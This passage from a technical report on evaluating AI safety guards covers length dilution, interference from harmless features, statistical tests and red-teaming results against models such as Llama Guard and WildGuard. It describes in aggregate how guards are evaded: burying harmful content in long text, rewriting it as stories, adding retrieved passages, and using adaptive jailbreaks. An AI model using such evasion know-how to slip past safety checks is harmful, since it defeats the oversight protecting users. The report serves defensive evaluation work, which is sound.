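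The guard's overall sensitivity would barely reveal the problem. If 95% of harmful messages had no surrounding text and 5% had 2,000 words around them, the guard would still catch about 97% overall. The homework service accepts essays of up to 1,500 words, a length that may exceed the detection limit. Tests at 1,000 and 1,500 words would show whether the service needs to handle long essays differently.

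Real guards do much worse than this invented one. Chen, Wu and Hu (2026), in *LongGuard*, placed labelled passages from 17 safety benchmarks in neutral Wikipedia text and tested 15 guard configurations. This is the share of harmful items that some of them detected, by total length in words:

| Guard | 256 | 1,024 | 4,096 | 16,384 | 32,768 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-safeguard 20B | 84% | 82% | 81% | 79% | 69% |
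| PolyGuard 7B | 92% | 89% | 87% | 74% | 50% |
| Qwen3Guard-Gen 8B (strict) | 88% | 85% | 80% | 63% | 33% |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 66% | 38% | 26% | 16% | 15% |
| WildGuard 7B | 86% | 76% | 14% | 2% | 0% |
| ShieldGemma 9B | 41% | 22% | 7% | 0% | 0% |

No guard reached a 95% detection rate even at 256 words, so none has a 95% detection limit on this test. A looser measure is how long the text can be before a guard loses more than a twentieth of the detection rate it had at 256 words. That point lies between 4,096 and 16,384 words for gpt-oss-safeguard, between 1,024 and 4,096 for PolyGuard and Qwen3Guard, and below 1,024 for Llama Guard 3, WildGuard and ShieldGemma.

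Some of the errors at 32,768 words came from unusable outputs, which Chen and colleagues counted as wrong whatever the correct answer was. At that length, 39.7% of WildGuard's outputs and 6.5% of gpt-oss-safeguard's were unusable. This scoring also lowered WildGuard's measured specificity, because an unreadable verdict on a harmless text counted as a false alarm.

To separate dilution from length, Chen and colleagues also filled the whole text with copies of the harmful passage. Average detection fell from 85% at 256 words to 68% at 32,768, compared with a fall from 76% to 25% in Wikipedia text. Most of the loss therefore comes from dilution, though very long inputs also reduce detection somewhat by themselves. In prompts of 16,384 words, detection was about 31 percentage points higher on average when the harmful passage was at the start or end than when it was in the middle. A developer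 that always puts the harmful passage first would therefore overstate how well its guard handles long prompts.

A common remedy is to split the text into chunks, check each one, and flag the whole text if the guard flags any chunk. Chen and colleagues tried this with six guards, choosing the chunk size by length and type of text. It raised the average F1 from 65 to 82 (out of 100), but the false-alarm rate rose from 17% to 29%. Each chunk adds another chance of a false alarm, so if the homework service split 1,500-word essays into six chunks, each with an independent 2% chance of a false alarm, it would wrongly flag about 11% of harmless essays. An adopter that plans to split texts therefore needs specificity measured on whole texts.

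Chen and colleagues' texts are artificial, because the harmful passage often has nothing to do with the encyclopedia article around it. Detection also fell as the texts got longer when they used real conversations, computer code or Chinese text as filler. Still, a pupil's essay that drifts from the history of explosives into instructions for making one may be easier or harder to catch than an inserted paragraph. The test set in *AprielGuard* is closer to real use, with long conversations, incident summaries and operational reports.

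Evidence on mild harm in long texts is weaker still. *BingoGuard* grades replies by severity and *LongGuard* varies text length, but neither does both. *Evaluating the Sensitivity of LLMs to Harmful Contents in Long Input* (2025) varies length, position and how explicit the harmful content is, but it tests general-purpose language models instead of guards. A developer could fill the gap by running the dilution test separately at each severity level. The most useful test for the homework service would place general instructions, such as an outline of how to make a weapon, in the middle of a 1,500-word essay.

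## Testing for interference from harmless features

A guard that gives a message the same verdict on every run can still change that verdict when a pupil adds something harmless, such as a paragraph from a textbook. This is an example of interference. Medical laboratories have had a standard way to test for it since 1986, and most of the method works for guards.

### How laboratories test for interference

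*A Reference chart for clinical biochemical tests of hemolyzed serum samples* gives an example from potassium tests. A normal result is between 3.5 and 5.5 millimoles per litre, but the fluid inside red blood cells contains about 150. If 1% of the cells in a sample burst, the result rises by 1.5, so a healthy patient's 4.5 becomes an abnormal 6.0. Interference can also hide disease. Biotin, a vitamin that some people take for their hair and nails, can make certain blood tests for heart damage read too low. According to *Contemporary Biomarker Strategies for Patients with Chest Pain*, reports of such results led the FDA to issue a warning.

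To find out whether a substance interferes with a test, a laboratory splits a patient's sample, adds the substance to one half, and measures both. CLSI's *Interference Screening in Clinical Chemistry* calls this paired-difference testing. Because both halves come from the same patient, differences between patients can't explain a difference between the results. The standard for these tests is EP07, now in its third edition, *Interference Testing in Clinical Chemistry* (McEnroe, Dimeski and colleagues, 2018). CLSI reaffirmed that edition in October 2022 and added a step-by-step guide in March 2026.

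The comparison is fair only if the two halves differ in nothing else. *Analytical validation of an ultrasensitive multiplexed immunoassay for blood-based biomarkers* added 15 common substances to blood samples in a solvent, so it added the same volume of plain solvent to the other halves. Laboratories also decide in advance how large a difference they will accept. *Application of the latest CLSI EP guidelines in light-initiated chemiluminescent assay* set the limit at 15%. If a substance caused a larger difference, the laboratory tested it at a range of concentrations to see how the error grew.

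For a yes/no test, interference means that the answer changes. Dekarz, Gawrońska and colleagues (2026), in *Development and Analytical Evaluation of Urine-Based Test for Detection of Pancreatic Cancer*, added bacteria or yeast to urine from patients and healthy volunteers. They paired treated samples with untreated ones and counted only pairs in which the untreated sample gave the right answer. For each of six microorganisms, the answer changed in four or five of nine such pairs, mostly from a correct negative to a false positive. Estimates from nine pairs are very rough (the 95% interval for four of nine runs from 19% to 73%), and the contamination was deliberately extreme. Still, the result led Dekarz and colleagues to recommend caution when a patient may have a urinary infection.

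McEnroe and colleagues want manufacturers to look for interference while designing a test, because laboratories "cannot easily detect error caused by interferents." Adopters of guards have the same difficulty. If a pasted paragraph causes a guard to miss a harmful message, the adopter sees only that the message passed. Even a careful developer won't find every interfering feature, just as CLSI warns that no practical strategy can identify every interfering substance. A good result therefore applies only to the features the developer tested.

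### Making pairs for a guard

The developer can use the intended-use statement to list harmless features likely to appear in real messages. For the homework service, these include pasted worksheets, textbook passages, spelling mistakes, creative writing and the alarming vocabulary of history lessons. The developer then takes a set of harmful and harmless messages and makes a second version of each that differs in only one of these features.

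Adding some features also changes the message in other ways. A textbook passage, for example, makes it longer, and the dilution tests described earlier show that length alone can hide harmful content. The developer therefore needs a control, such as a neutral passage of the same length. If both passages change the verdict equally often, the textbook style isn't the cause.

People should then label the second versions without seeing the original labels. This step is especially important if a language model did the rewriting, because the model may have softened a threat or dropped a dangerous detail. The developer should remove any pair whose label changed and report how many it removed.

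Finally, the developer runs the guard on both versions with every setting fixed, and runs the originals again to measure repeat disagreement. The flip rate is the share of pairs in which the two versions get different verdicts. For 500 harmful and 500 harmless messages, the counts might be (the numbers are invented):

| Feature added | Harmful: flagged, then let through | Harmful: let through, then flagged | Harmless: let through, then flagged | Harmless: flagged, then let through |
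|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (a second run) | 2 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Spelling mistakes | 5 | 4 | 2 | 3 |
| Textbook passage | 41 | 6 | 2 | 12 |
| Story form | 26 | 8 | 24 | 3 |

Spelling mistakes change nine verdicts on harmful messages, compared with five when the messages are left unaltered, so the difference could easily be noise. The textbook passage makes the guard more lenient, with 35 more misses and 10 fewer false alarms. Story form makes it worse at telling harmful from harmless messages, with 18 more misses and 21 more false alarms.

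The developer couldn't see this difference between textbook passages and stories from the counts for harmful messages alone. In both rows, most flips on harmful messages go from right to wrong. We would expect the same pattern from a feature that changes verdicts at random, because a guard that starts out mostly right has more right verdicts to flip than wrong ones. The developer also needs the harmless messages to find out whether a feature pushes the guard in one direction.

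The developer should also state the denominator of its flip rate. If it counts only items that the guard first judged correctly, as Dekarz and colleagues did with their urine samples, every flip is a new error. Ordinary variation between repeat runs then looks like damage too, so the developer should calculate repeat disagreement on initially correct items only before comparing the two rates.

### McNemar's test

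McNemar's test checks whether flips in one direction outnumber flips in the other by more than chance would explain. A real example comes from Zhou, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Style Over Substance*, who placed fixed sentences around 600 chatbot replies, half of them harmful and half refusals. They left the replies themselves unchanged, down to the last byte. Eight automatic judges assessed both versions, including two guards, Llama Guard 4 and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b. With one of the nine additions, Llama Guard 4's verdicts on the harmful replies were:

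| | With addition: unsafe | With addition: safe | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original: unsafe | 243 | 34 | 277 |
| Original: safe | 1 | 22 | 23 |
| Total | 244 | 56 | 300 |

The guard first judged 277 of the 300 harmful replies correctly, but 34 of those verdicts (12.3%) flipped. The guard also changed one of its 23 incorrect verdicts to a correct one.

The test ignores the 265 replies whose verdicts stayed the same. If the addition had no overall effect in either direction, each of the 35 changed verdicts would be equally likely to have gone either way, like a coin toss. With b flips in one direction and c in the other, the formula is:

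z = (b − c) / √(b + c) = (34 − 1) / √35 = 5.6

By convention, a value above 1.96 or below −1.96 is strong enough evidence of a real difference. The p-value is the chance of a split at least this uneven if both directions were equally likely. An exact calculation, which treats each case as a fair coin toss, gives about 1 in 480 million for a split of 34 to 1. For a split of 20 to 15, it would be about 50%, which is no evidence of a direction.

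The exact McNemar test is too cautious when there are few flips. Fagerland, Lydersen and Laake (2013), in *The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data*, compared versions of the test in 9,595 scenarios with no true difference. The exact version wrongly found a difference only 2% of the time on average, below the allowed 5%, which makes it more likely to miss real effects. They recommend the "mid-p" version, which subtracts the probability of the observed split from the exact two-sided p-value. In one of their medical examples, where changes split 16 to 6, the exact p-value is 0.053 and the mid-p value is 0.035. For Llama Guard 4, the choice between the two versions makes no practical difference.

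A developer that tests many features will find some apparent effects by luck. With 20 features and no real interference, it should expect about one p-value below 0.05. Zhou and colleagues used Holm's correction for their nine additions. To count as significant, the smallest of the nine p-values has to be below 0.05/9, the next smallest below 0.05/8, and so on. The procedure stops at the first p-value that misses its threshold.

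McNemar's test can also miss serious interference. If 50 verdicts flip one way and 50 the other, z is zero even though a harmless feature changed the verdict on 100 messages. The developer therefore also has to compare the flip rate with repeat disagreement.

### Guards that moved and guards that did not

Guards sometimes give different verdicts when rerun on the same reply, which affects how to interpret several results in *Style Over Substance*. When Zhou and colleagues reran Llama Guard 4 on the altered replies, it disagreed with itself on only 0.33% of them, and 11.9% of its verdicts flipped on all three runs. Taking a majority vote over the three runs would not have removed those flips. By contrast, no addition flipped more than 1.2% of gpt-oss-safeguard-20b's correct verdicts, which is less than the 1.5% of replies on which that guard was inconsistent when nothing changed. A general-purpose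 DeepSeek model had flip rates of up to 3.5%, also below the 4.8% of replies on which it was inconsistent.

Zhou and colleagues describe both results as below the noise, but they measure noise as the share of replies whose three repeated verdicts weren't unanimous. Comparing two runs at a time gives a lower disagreement rate, about 1.0% for gpt-oss-safeguard-20b and 3.2% for DeepSeek. The flip rates are about equal to these lower rates, so there is still no good evidence of interference in either model.

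The published flip rates count only new errors, so they can hide large effects. Another addition made Llama Guard 4 change 16 verdicts on harmful replies, all from wrong to right, so its published flip rate is 0%. An average over all harms can also hide a weakness on specific harms. The 34 flips were most frequent among replies about privacy (35%) and disinformation (33%), and none involved malware or hacking.

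Two people checked 100 of the flips found across the judges and confirmed 90 as errors by the judge. The other ten came from wrong labels in the original benchmark. This is reassuring, though one of the two was an author and the other saw only 40 of the 145 items in the check. About 60% of the replies stop mid-sentence, and some of the additions resemble deliberate attempts to fool a guard, which need separate testing. Interference differed greatly between guards, but these results are a poor estimate of how often it would happen in a school.

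### Harmless documents around a query

Many chatbots search a collection of documents for passages related to a question and add them to the prompt, a technique called retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). The homework service might add textbook pages this way. *RAG Makes Guardrails Brittle?* (She, Peterson and colleagues, 2025) tested whether such passages interfere with five models used as guards. Three were Llama Guard 2, 3 and 4. The other two were OpenAI's general-purpose models gpt-oss-20b and gpt-oss-120b, which were given instructions to act as guards.

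She and her colleagues collected 6,795 harmful queries from seven benchmarks. Each guard judged every query alone and then with the five Wikipedia passages that matched it best. For a second test, eight language models wrote 54,179 replies to the queries. The guards judged each reply twice, once with the original query and once with the passages added to the query. A third test used 1,569 harmless queries that sound harmful.

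| Content judged | Average flip rate | Flips from right to wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful queries | 10.9% (range 3% to 24%) | 72% |
| Replies to harmful queries | 8.4% (range 5% to 15%) | 64% of 150 flips checked by hand |
| Harmless queries | about 14% | 33% |

The average miss rate on harmful queries rose by about 7 percentage points. If every message to the homework service came with such passages and its guard reacted the same way, the guard would miss about 70 more harmful messages a day.

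She and colleagues don't report how often verdicts changed on a plain rerun, but rerun noise should flip as many verdicts from wrong to right as from right to wrong. Even a guard that combined the lowest flip rate in the study (3%, or about 204 queries) with the least lopsided split (61% from right to wrong) would have a z of about 3.1 in McNemar's test, so noise alone is unlikely to explain the results for any of the five guards.

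For harmless queries, most of the verdicts that changed went from wrong to right, so the passages moved verdicts towards "safe" whether or not the query was harmful. She et al. suggest that the guards may associate encyclopedia text with safe content. A developer that tested only harmless queries would conclude that the passages improved its guard.

Verdicts on replies followed a less clear pattern. She and colleagues conclude that passages often make guards miss harmful replies. But of the 200 flips on replies that they labelled by hand (150 for harmful queries and 50 for harmless ones), 46.5% went from safe to unsafe, so the changes look more random than consistently in one direction. The sample for each guard is also small. Of the 30 flips checked per guard on replies to harmful queries, 10 went from right to wrong for Llama Guard 3 and 24 for Llama Guard 4.

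The guards' ranking also changed between the two tasks. The second most stable guard on queries, gpt-oss-20b, was the least stable on replies. Llama Guard 4 had the highest flip rate on queries (24%) but was the most stable of the three Llama Guards on replies. An adopter that plans to check both queries and replies needs interference results for each.

One passage was enough to cause many of the flips, and adding up to nine more had a modest effect. On queries, random passages caused fewer flips than relevant ones for three guards, but more for the other two. However, the passages came inside a template that told the model to answer using the documents, and the plain queries had no template, so the template may have caused some of the flips. She et al. could have separated the two effects by testing the template without any passages, just as a laboratory adds plain solvent to a control sample.

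Simple remedies helped only a little. More reasoning lowered gpt-oss-120b's flip rate by about 0.5 percentage points on queries and 1.5 on replies, but at the same setting gpt-oss-20b ran out of space before reaching a verdict in about 20% of cases. Telling the guards to ignore the documents reduced flips on replies for all five. On queries, it reduced flips for only three, and the share of flips that went from right to wrong rose for four. An easier solution for the homework service is to check the pupil's question before adding any textbook pages, though this won't help if the pupil pastes them in.

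### Replies rewritten as stories

A change of style can interfere even if the text contains nothing extra. For *Know Thy Judge* (2025), Eiras, Zemour and colleagues had a language model rewrite 100 chatbot replies, 50 of them harmful, as bullet points, news reports and stories. New human labels, made without access to the old ones, matched the originals for 99% or 100% of replies in each style. Bullet points made little difference to the guards, but stories had larger effects:

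| Guard | Miss rate, original | Miss rate, story | False-alarm rate, original | False-alarm rate, story |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench classifier | 12% | 36% | 22% | 14% |
| ShieldGemma 9B | 50% | 70% | 10% | 4% |
| WildGuard | 2% | 12% | 12% | 6% |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 4% | 2% | 12% | 18% |

The average miss rate on stories rose from 17% to 30%, but the change varied by guard. The rate rose for three guards, by more than the average increase for two of them, and fell slightly for Llama Guard 3.

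The test used only 50 harmful replies, so the largest rise in the miss rate, 24 percentage points, is just 12 replies, but it is probably real. The HarmBench classifier missed 6 of the original replies and 18 of the stories. In the least favourable case, it caught those 6 as stories and missed 18 others, which still gives an exact McNemar p-value of 0.02. WildGuard's rise is five replies, with a p-value between 0.06 and 0.13, so it may well be chance. None of these p-values is corrected for the number of guards and styles tested.

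The human labels record whether a story is harmful but not how harmful, and a language model that turns instructions into a narrative may leave out quantities or steps. Some of the extra misses could therefore reflect the detection limit rather than interference. Grading both versions for severity would distinguish these two causes. Zhou and colleagues avoided the problem by leaving the reply unchanged, but that method can't test a complete change of style.

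Ordinary rewording can have a similar effect. *Guarding the Meaning* (2025) reports how often paraphrases changed the verdicts of six guards, grouped by original confidence. Fewer than 1% of confident "safe" verdicts flipped, but 36% to 75% of confident "unsafe" ones did. A confidence group can contain few items, so a developer should publish the counts along with the percentages. If these rates hold more widely, raising the threshold to keep only confident flags won't protect an adopter from changes in wording.

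### Harmless text with alarming words

Interference can also cause false alarms. Researchers built XSTest (2024) and OR-Bench (2025) to measure how often chatbots refuse innocent questions that sound dangerous, and guard developers now use both. *A Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning Framework for LLM Guardrails* (2026) gives the example of the word "kill", which is harmless in a question about stopping a computer process. A guard that reacts to individual words may still flag the question.

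Recent guards do fairly well on XSTest. The same paper reports that its guard, Arbiter, raised false alarms on 12 of the 250 safe prompts (4.8%). *Efficient Safety Guardrails through Latent Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning with On-Demand Trace Reconstruction* (2026) reports a lower false-alarm rate for a newer guard, LR-Guard.

A guard can achieve a low false-alarm rate by flagging very little, so its results on harmful prompts must also be reported. XSTest includes harmful prompts for this comparison. *IndicGuard* (2026), a paper on a guard for Indian languages, reports no false alarms on the safe prompts, but the guard was right on only 58.57% of the harmful ones. The paper still presents the lack of false alarms as evidence of well-judged boundaries. An F1 score alone isn't enough either, because the false-alarm rate is more direct evidence of how much a guard relies on keywords. *A Lightweight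 Explainable Guardrail for Prompt Safety* (2026) treats its F1 of 92.91 on XSTest as a sign that its guard relies less on them.

Other tests suggest that alarming words remain a problem. *SelfGuard* (2026) tested detectors that look for jailbreaks in images and text together. Its own detector wrongly flagged 18% of harmless queries with alarming wording, compared with 4% of harmless queries whose image and text didn't match. The other detectors wrongly flagged 45% to 82% of the alarmingly worded queries.

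Harmless prompts that contain more alarming words can also produce more false alarms. Lek and colleagues tested guards on harmless prompts containing one, two or three words typical of prompt injections. Between the prompts with one such word and those with three, the false-alarm rate rose from 1.8% to 10.6% for Granite Guardian, from 0% to 3.5% for Qwen3Guard, and from 0% to 2.7% for Llama Guard 4. Their own guard, LLaDA-Guard, had no false alarms. Judging by the percentages, each group had about 113 prompts, so a guard that scored 0% could have a true rate of up to about 3%. The groups also contain different prompts, so something other than the number of alarming words may explain part of the rise.

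A paired test would remove that doubt. In *Faithful Latent Harm Monitors Work No Better Than the Model's Own Behaviour*, Mishra, Chatterjee and Maniyar (2026) show how to build one. They took 236 harmless instructions and changed one or two words in each to sound violent or criminal, while keeping the request harmless. The homework service could pair "How do I close a frozen program?" with "How do I kill a frozen program?" If the guard flags only the second question, the word "kill" is the cause, but if it flags both, something else is.

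The service should also estimate how common such wording is in its traffic. Suppose 10% of its 99,000 harmless messages a day contain alarming words, and the guard wrongly flags 10% of those and 2% of the rest. It would raise 990 false alarms on messages with alarming words and 1,782 on the others, so a tenth of the harmless messages would account for more than a third of the false alarms.

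## Judging claims of resistance to deliberate evasion

A textbook passage may hide a harmful message from the guard by accident, but a user who wants a forbidden answer can search for wording that has the same effect. If one rewording in a hundred changes the guard's verdict, an ordinary pupil will rarely use it by chance, while someone who tries several hundred will probably find one. A test of evasion therefore has to measure how much effort it takes to find an input that gets past the guard, whereas interference tests measure the effect of features chosen in advance.

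Laboratory standards provide little guidance on people who adapt to the test. The nearest parallel is probably someone trying to pass a drug test, but that person gets few attempts and can't practise on the laboratory's equipment.

Standards for testing AI don't yet provide a way to judge claims of resistance to deliberate evasion. *Best Practice* (2026), from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, leaves out red teaming (structured attempts to find a system's weaknesses). ISO/IEC plans a specification for red teaming, *Artificial intelligence — Testing of AI — Part 7*, but the project began only in April 2025.

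### Guards with public weights

Someone who downloads a guard to practise evading it can see its score for every attempt. Nobody can limit the number of attempts or close the user's account, and the adopter never learns about the failed attempts. A person who finds one prompt that works can share the wording, so the homework service has to consider pupils who copy a prompt from a forum as well as the few who could invent one.

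Public weights also slow repairs. The operator of a hosted guard can replace it for every customer at once, but downloaded copies stay vulnerable until each adopter updates.

Public weights also help honest testers. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) write that outside evaluators of frontier AI models often get limited access, limited information and little time. The developer of an open guard can't blame limited access for a lack of outside tests. In a fair test of such a guard, the testers should have its weights and scores, since real attackers will have both.

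### What a robustness claim should state

A report on the homework service's guard might contain these entries (all invented):

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Testers | Three people at an outside security firm, paid by the developer but free to publish |
| Target | Version 2.1, threshold 0.5, the service's pupil safety policy, prompts only |
| Effort | 120 hours in total, with up to 200 attempts per harmful request |
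| Access | Weights and scores |
| Method | Attacks adapted to this guard, with a list of known prompts reported separately |
| Success | The guard passes a message that two people still judge harmful and the main model can understand |
| Result | At least one attempt succeeded for 46 of 60 requests, at a false-alarm rate of 2% |
| After the patch | The same team, with the same effort, succeeded on 31 of 60 new requests |

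OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) recommends reporting much of this, including the exact safeguards tested, the attack strategy and the budget, and matching the test to the expected adversary. A test with too little effort supports only claims about simple attacks, and one with too large a budget can overstate the danger. The UK AI Security Institute's *Principles for safeguard evaluation* similarly advises developers to name the attackers they have in mind. A few hours of attempts by non-experts might closely match what the homework service's pupils would try, but would provide little evidence about whether a guard could stop expert weapon-makers.

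Independent testing matters because developers tend to test for the weaknesses they already thought of. The Frontier Model Forum (2025), an association of AI developers, notes that outsiders can use their own methods to test whether a safety conclusion holds. An outside team that only reruns the developer's prompts adds much less evidence.

A report on a guard's resistance to evasion should include its false-alarm rate, because a guard that flags everything is impossible to evade. GovAI's *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse* recommends reporting how easily users can bypass safeguards along with false alarms on harmless prompts.

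A claim of resistance to evasion should also name the task on which the guard was tested. Li and colleagues ran 50 attack variants against several systems. Forged inputs that never got past Jev in a moderation task made it miss 19% to 29% of the phishing emails it normally flagged. One attack made Llama Guard 3 miss 62% of the phishing emails it normally flagged, but made Prompt Guard 2, another purpose-built guard, more likely to flag emails. Results for one guard or task may therefore not apply to another.

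### Counting attempts and successes

Success rates are meaningless without the number of attempts, as the earlier example of ten rewordings showed. For k independent attempts, each with a chance p of success, the chance of at least one success is:

1 − (1 − p)^k

*Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) criticises a published comparison in which one attack method succeeded on 89% of requests and another on 31%. The method that appeared stronger had 392 tries per request, while the other had one. With 392 tries, even a 1% chance per try gives a 98% chance of at least one success. The paper compares the mistake to judging one medical treatment by two-year survival and another by three-year survival.

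Errors in judging success also distort the figures. Chouldechova and colleagues give the expected result, which in this report's terms is:

measured success rate = sensitivity × true rate + false-alarm rate × (1 − true rate)

Here, sensitivity and false-alarm rate describe the judge, the person or model that decides whether each attack worked. *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026) checked its automatic judge against human labels on 600 attempts. The judge missed 23.6% of real successes and counted 2.3% of failures as successes. With those error rates, a true success rate of 1% would appear as about 3%, and a true rate of 50% as about 39%. A developer should therefore have people check the claimed successes and a sample of the failures.

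As in interference tests, someone also has to check that the altered message is still harmful, because letting through a message that has become unintelligible does little damage.

This arithmetic isn't needed to prove that a weakness exists. Chouldechova and colleagues acknowledge that red teaming is often used to find examples of failure rather than to measure a rate. One confirmed evasion disproves a claim that a guard can't be evaded, however many attempts it took.

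### The Joint Research Centre's test of 15 guards

In November 2025, the European Commission's Joint Research Centre published one of the broadest tests of guards under attack, *On Guardrail Models’ Robustness to Mutations and Adversarial Attacks*. Bassani and Sanchez (2025) tested 13 guard models and two setups of a general-purpose Mistral model used as a guard. They started with 100 plainly harmful prompts and 100 harmless ones, then made simple changes to the prompts and separately applied published methods for defeating chatbots' safety training.

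Simple changes to prompts could evade most of the guards. The table shows results for one group of these changes. For harmful prompts, the tester could pick the change that worked best on each prompt. For harmless prompts, the table gives each guard's worst result with a single kind of change.

| Models | Harmful prompts missed, original | Harmful prompts missed, changed | Harmless prompts flagged, original | Harmless prompts flagged, changed |
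|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four Granite Guardian models | 0–1% | 0–5% | 1–3% | 19–62% |
| The other 11 | 0–28% | 20–56% | 0–1% | 0–3% |

The Granite Guardian models look far more robust than the rest when judged on harmful prompts alone. Their results on harmless prompts suggest that they were partly reacting to the changes made to a prompt, regardless of what it requested. Some adopters might accept the resulting false alarms, but a homework service would block many innocent pupils.

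The differences between guards shrank under stronger attacks. One method in the study uses a guard's weights to search for a way past it. In its weakest form, it succeeded on 8% to 97% of harmful prompts, depending on the guard, and on 44.5% on average. In its strongest form, the range was 81% to 100%. An adopter that compared guards only under the weak form might choose one that offers almost no more protection than the others against a determined attacker.

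The study used only English prompts and open guard models, which mostly have fewer than 10 billion parameters and predate many of the guards released in 2026. It also didn't test whether a main model would have refused the prompts the guards missed. Bassani and Sanchez warn that their test can reveal weaknesses but can't establish general robustness, since a guard that does well on 100 blatant prompts may do worse on subtler ones.

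### Why old attack prompts are weak evidence

Many developers report how a guard performs on a fixed list of known attack prompts. Such a list takes little effort to run and helps catch old weaknesses that return in a new version. But a developer can train on the same prompts, deliberately or by accident, and the guard may then flag them by their wording rather than their harm. Timm and colleagues adapted public attacks instead of copying them because they expected companies to have patched the published prompts.

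Bassani and Sanchez found signs of this problem in the four Granite Guardian models. The models missed at most 2% of harmful prompts when the researchers used one well-known published attack. When the researchers reworded the attack but kept its logic, the same models missed 29% to 98%. All four had also flagged every harmless prompt in at least one version of the original attack, which suggests that they had learned to recognise the attack's text. The researchers suspect that the training data included the attack or something similar, but couldn't confirm this without access to the data.

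Even an unfamiliar list gives the attacker only a fixed set of moves. *A Layered Input-Output Defense for Open-Weight Language Models under Adaptive Jailbreak Attack* (2026) compares levels of attack on 100 harmful requests:

| Attacker | Successes without the defence | Successes with the defence |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed prompts | 33 | 11 |
| Attacker that never saw the replies | 70 | 41 |
| Attacker that adapted to the replies | 72 | 48 |

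The defence cut successful attacks by two thirds against fixed prompts but by only one third against the adaptive attacker, so the fixed test overstated its benefit. Most of the adaptive attacker's extra successes came even when it could not see the replies, so hiding a guard's verdicts from users may protect it less than an adopter would hope.

*Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) reports a similar gap. Defences that did best on a fixed test, including the guard PIGuard, let through up to 50% of adaptive attacks. That comparison probably exaggerates the gap, because the fixed test had 420 cases while the adaptive test had 40, chosen because they were vulnerable. But the pattern is common. In *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), testers who adapted their attacks bypassed 12 published defences, most of them more than 90% of the time,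 although the original evaluations of most had found near-zero attack success rates.

Testers also need new attacks after a patch, and time to adapt to the patched version. If they find 46 ways past the homework service's guard and the developer trains on all 46, rerunning those attacks will show a large improvement whether or not the underlying weakness is gone. This requirement is stricter than testing ordinary accuracy on new prompts, because the attacks must come from someone trying to defeat this particular guard.

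### Tests that find nothing

A test in which no attack succeeds shows only that any weakness was hard to find with the effort spent. Timm and colleagues at the nonprofit FAR.AI looked for universal jailbreaks in leading AI models with their safeguards switched on. They counted a jailbreak as universal if it worked on at least 75% of the harmful requests in a subject such as chemistry or cybersecurity. They assembled 1,000 attacks at random from known components, and one experienced tester designed another 500.

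| Model | Random attacks that were universal | Expert attacks that were universal |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 of 1,000 | 385 of 500 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 of 1,000 | 231 of 500 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 of 1,000 | 0 of 500 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 of 1,000 | 0 of 500 |

The share of attacks that were universal rose with the testers' expertise, from 6.3% to 77% for Grok and from 1.8% to 46% for Gemini. A report that gives the number of attempts but not the testers' experience therefore omits much of what determines the result.

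If none of 1,000 random attempts succeeds, the 95% upper limit on the success rate is about 0.3%, by the calculation used earlier for miss rates. The components could be combined in more than 100 million ways, so a 0.3% success rate would still mean at least 300,000 successful combinations. The limit also applies only to attacks like those in the sample. Timm and colleagues left out methods that repeatedly adjust an attack to its target, which are often the most powerful.

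*Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (FAR.AI, 2026) estimates that finding a universal jailbreak for either of the two strongest models with FAR.AI's tools would cost more than $14,000, if one exists, but calls this "not a certificate of safety". That caution was justified, because *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* (Barton-Cooper and Gleave, 3 August 2026) mentions a universal jailbreak that drew help with cyberattacks from GPT-5.6 Sol. Gleave heads FAR.AI and helped write its technical report.

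Estimating the cost of an attack helps adopters because they can compare it with what the attacker would gain. Few pupils would spend $14,000 to get a forbidden answer from a homework chatbot. But the estimate goes out of date as attack tools improve, and the cost falls to almost nothing once somebody publishes a working prompt. The AI Security Institute therefore recommends reassessing safeguards regularly after release.

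### Whether to publish the results

Publishing attack results can help attackers. Working prompts are the most dangerous part, but attackers can also use a table of success rates to choose which guard to try first. Developers also have a commercial reason to withhold bad results, so it can be hard to tell whether they are doing so out of caution or embarrassment.

Barton-Cooper and Gleave argue that current arrangements protect companies' reputations more than the public. OpenAI and Anthropic pay outsiders to find certain jailbreaks, but their programmes for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks require non-disclosure agreements that cover all findings, even after a fix. Several other companies exclude jailbreaks from their reporting programmes. Google says it does this because fixing jailbreaks takes long-term work across several disciplines. Barton-Cooper and Gleave dispute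 this, because some methods can block a whole class of jailbreaks from a few examples.

Under the proposal, researchers would keep full prompts and harmful outputs confidential, but could describe their work in general terms after a fix or a waiting period. An independent organisation would eventually publish summary figures for each model, including how many jailbreaks people found, how severe they were and how long repairs took.

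Several testers already work roughly this way. Timm and colleagues published their totals and methods, removed operational details, and offered the full version to governments, developers and established security researchers. Bassani and Sanchez published results for every guard but are withholding their test materials until the research community has substantially addressed the weaknesses. Withholding prompts also prevents developers from training on them and lets testers reuse them.

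The case for publishing totals is particularly strong for openly released guards, because attackers can easily measure these guards' weaknesses in private. Keeping the totals secret mainly leaves adopters uninformed. The case for withholding prompts is also stronger than usual. Old copies stay in use long after the developer releases a fix, so publishing the prompts when the fix comes out would expose every adopter that hasn't updated.

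Keeping test prompts secret makes results harder to check. A developer could claim that a private test went well, and readers couldn't tell whether the prompts were weak or the definition of success was too generous. The developer could largely solve this by giving the prompts in confidence to a second team that reruns them and publishes its own totals. Publishing the test conditions, including the number of attempts, reveals almost nothing useful to an attacker, so a developer has no good security reason to withhold them.

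## Testing on data the developer did not choose

A developer can run nearly every test described so far on messages it collected or wrote itself. The results then depend partly on what the developer thought to include, and an adopter's users will send other things. The homework service therefore also needs results on messages that someone else chose.

### External validation in medicine

Medical researchers who build a model to predict disease usually set aside some of their patients and test the model on them. This is called internal validation, because the test patients come from the same hospitals as the rest. External validation uses patients from elsewhere, and ideally an independent team runs it.

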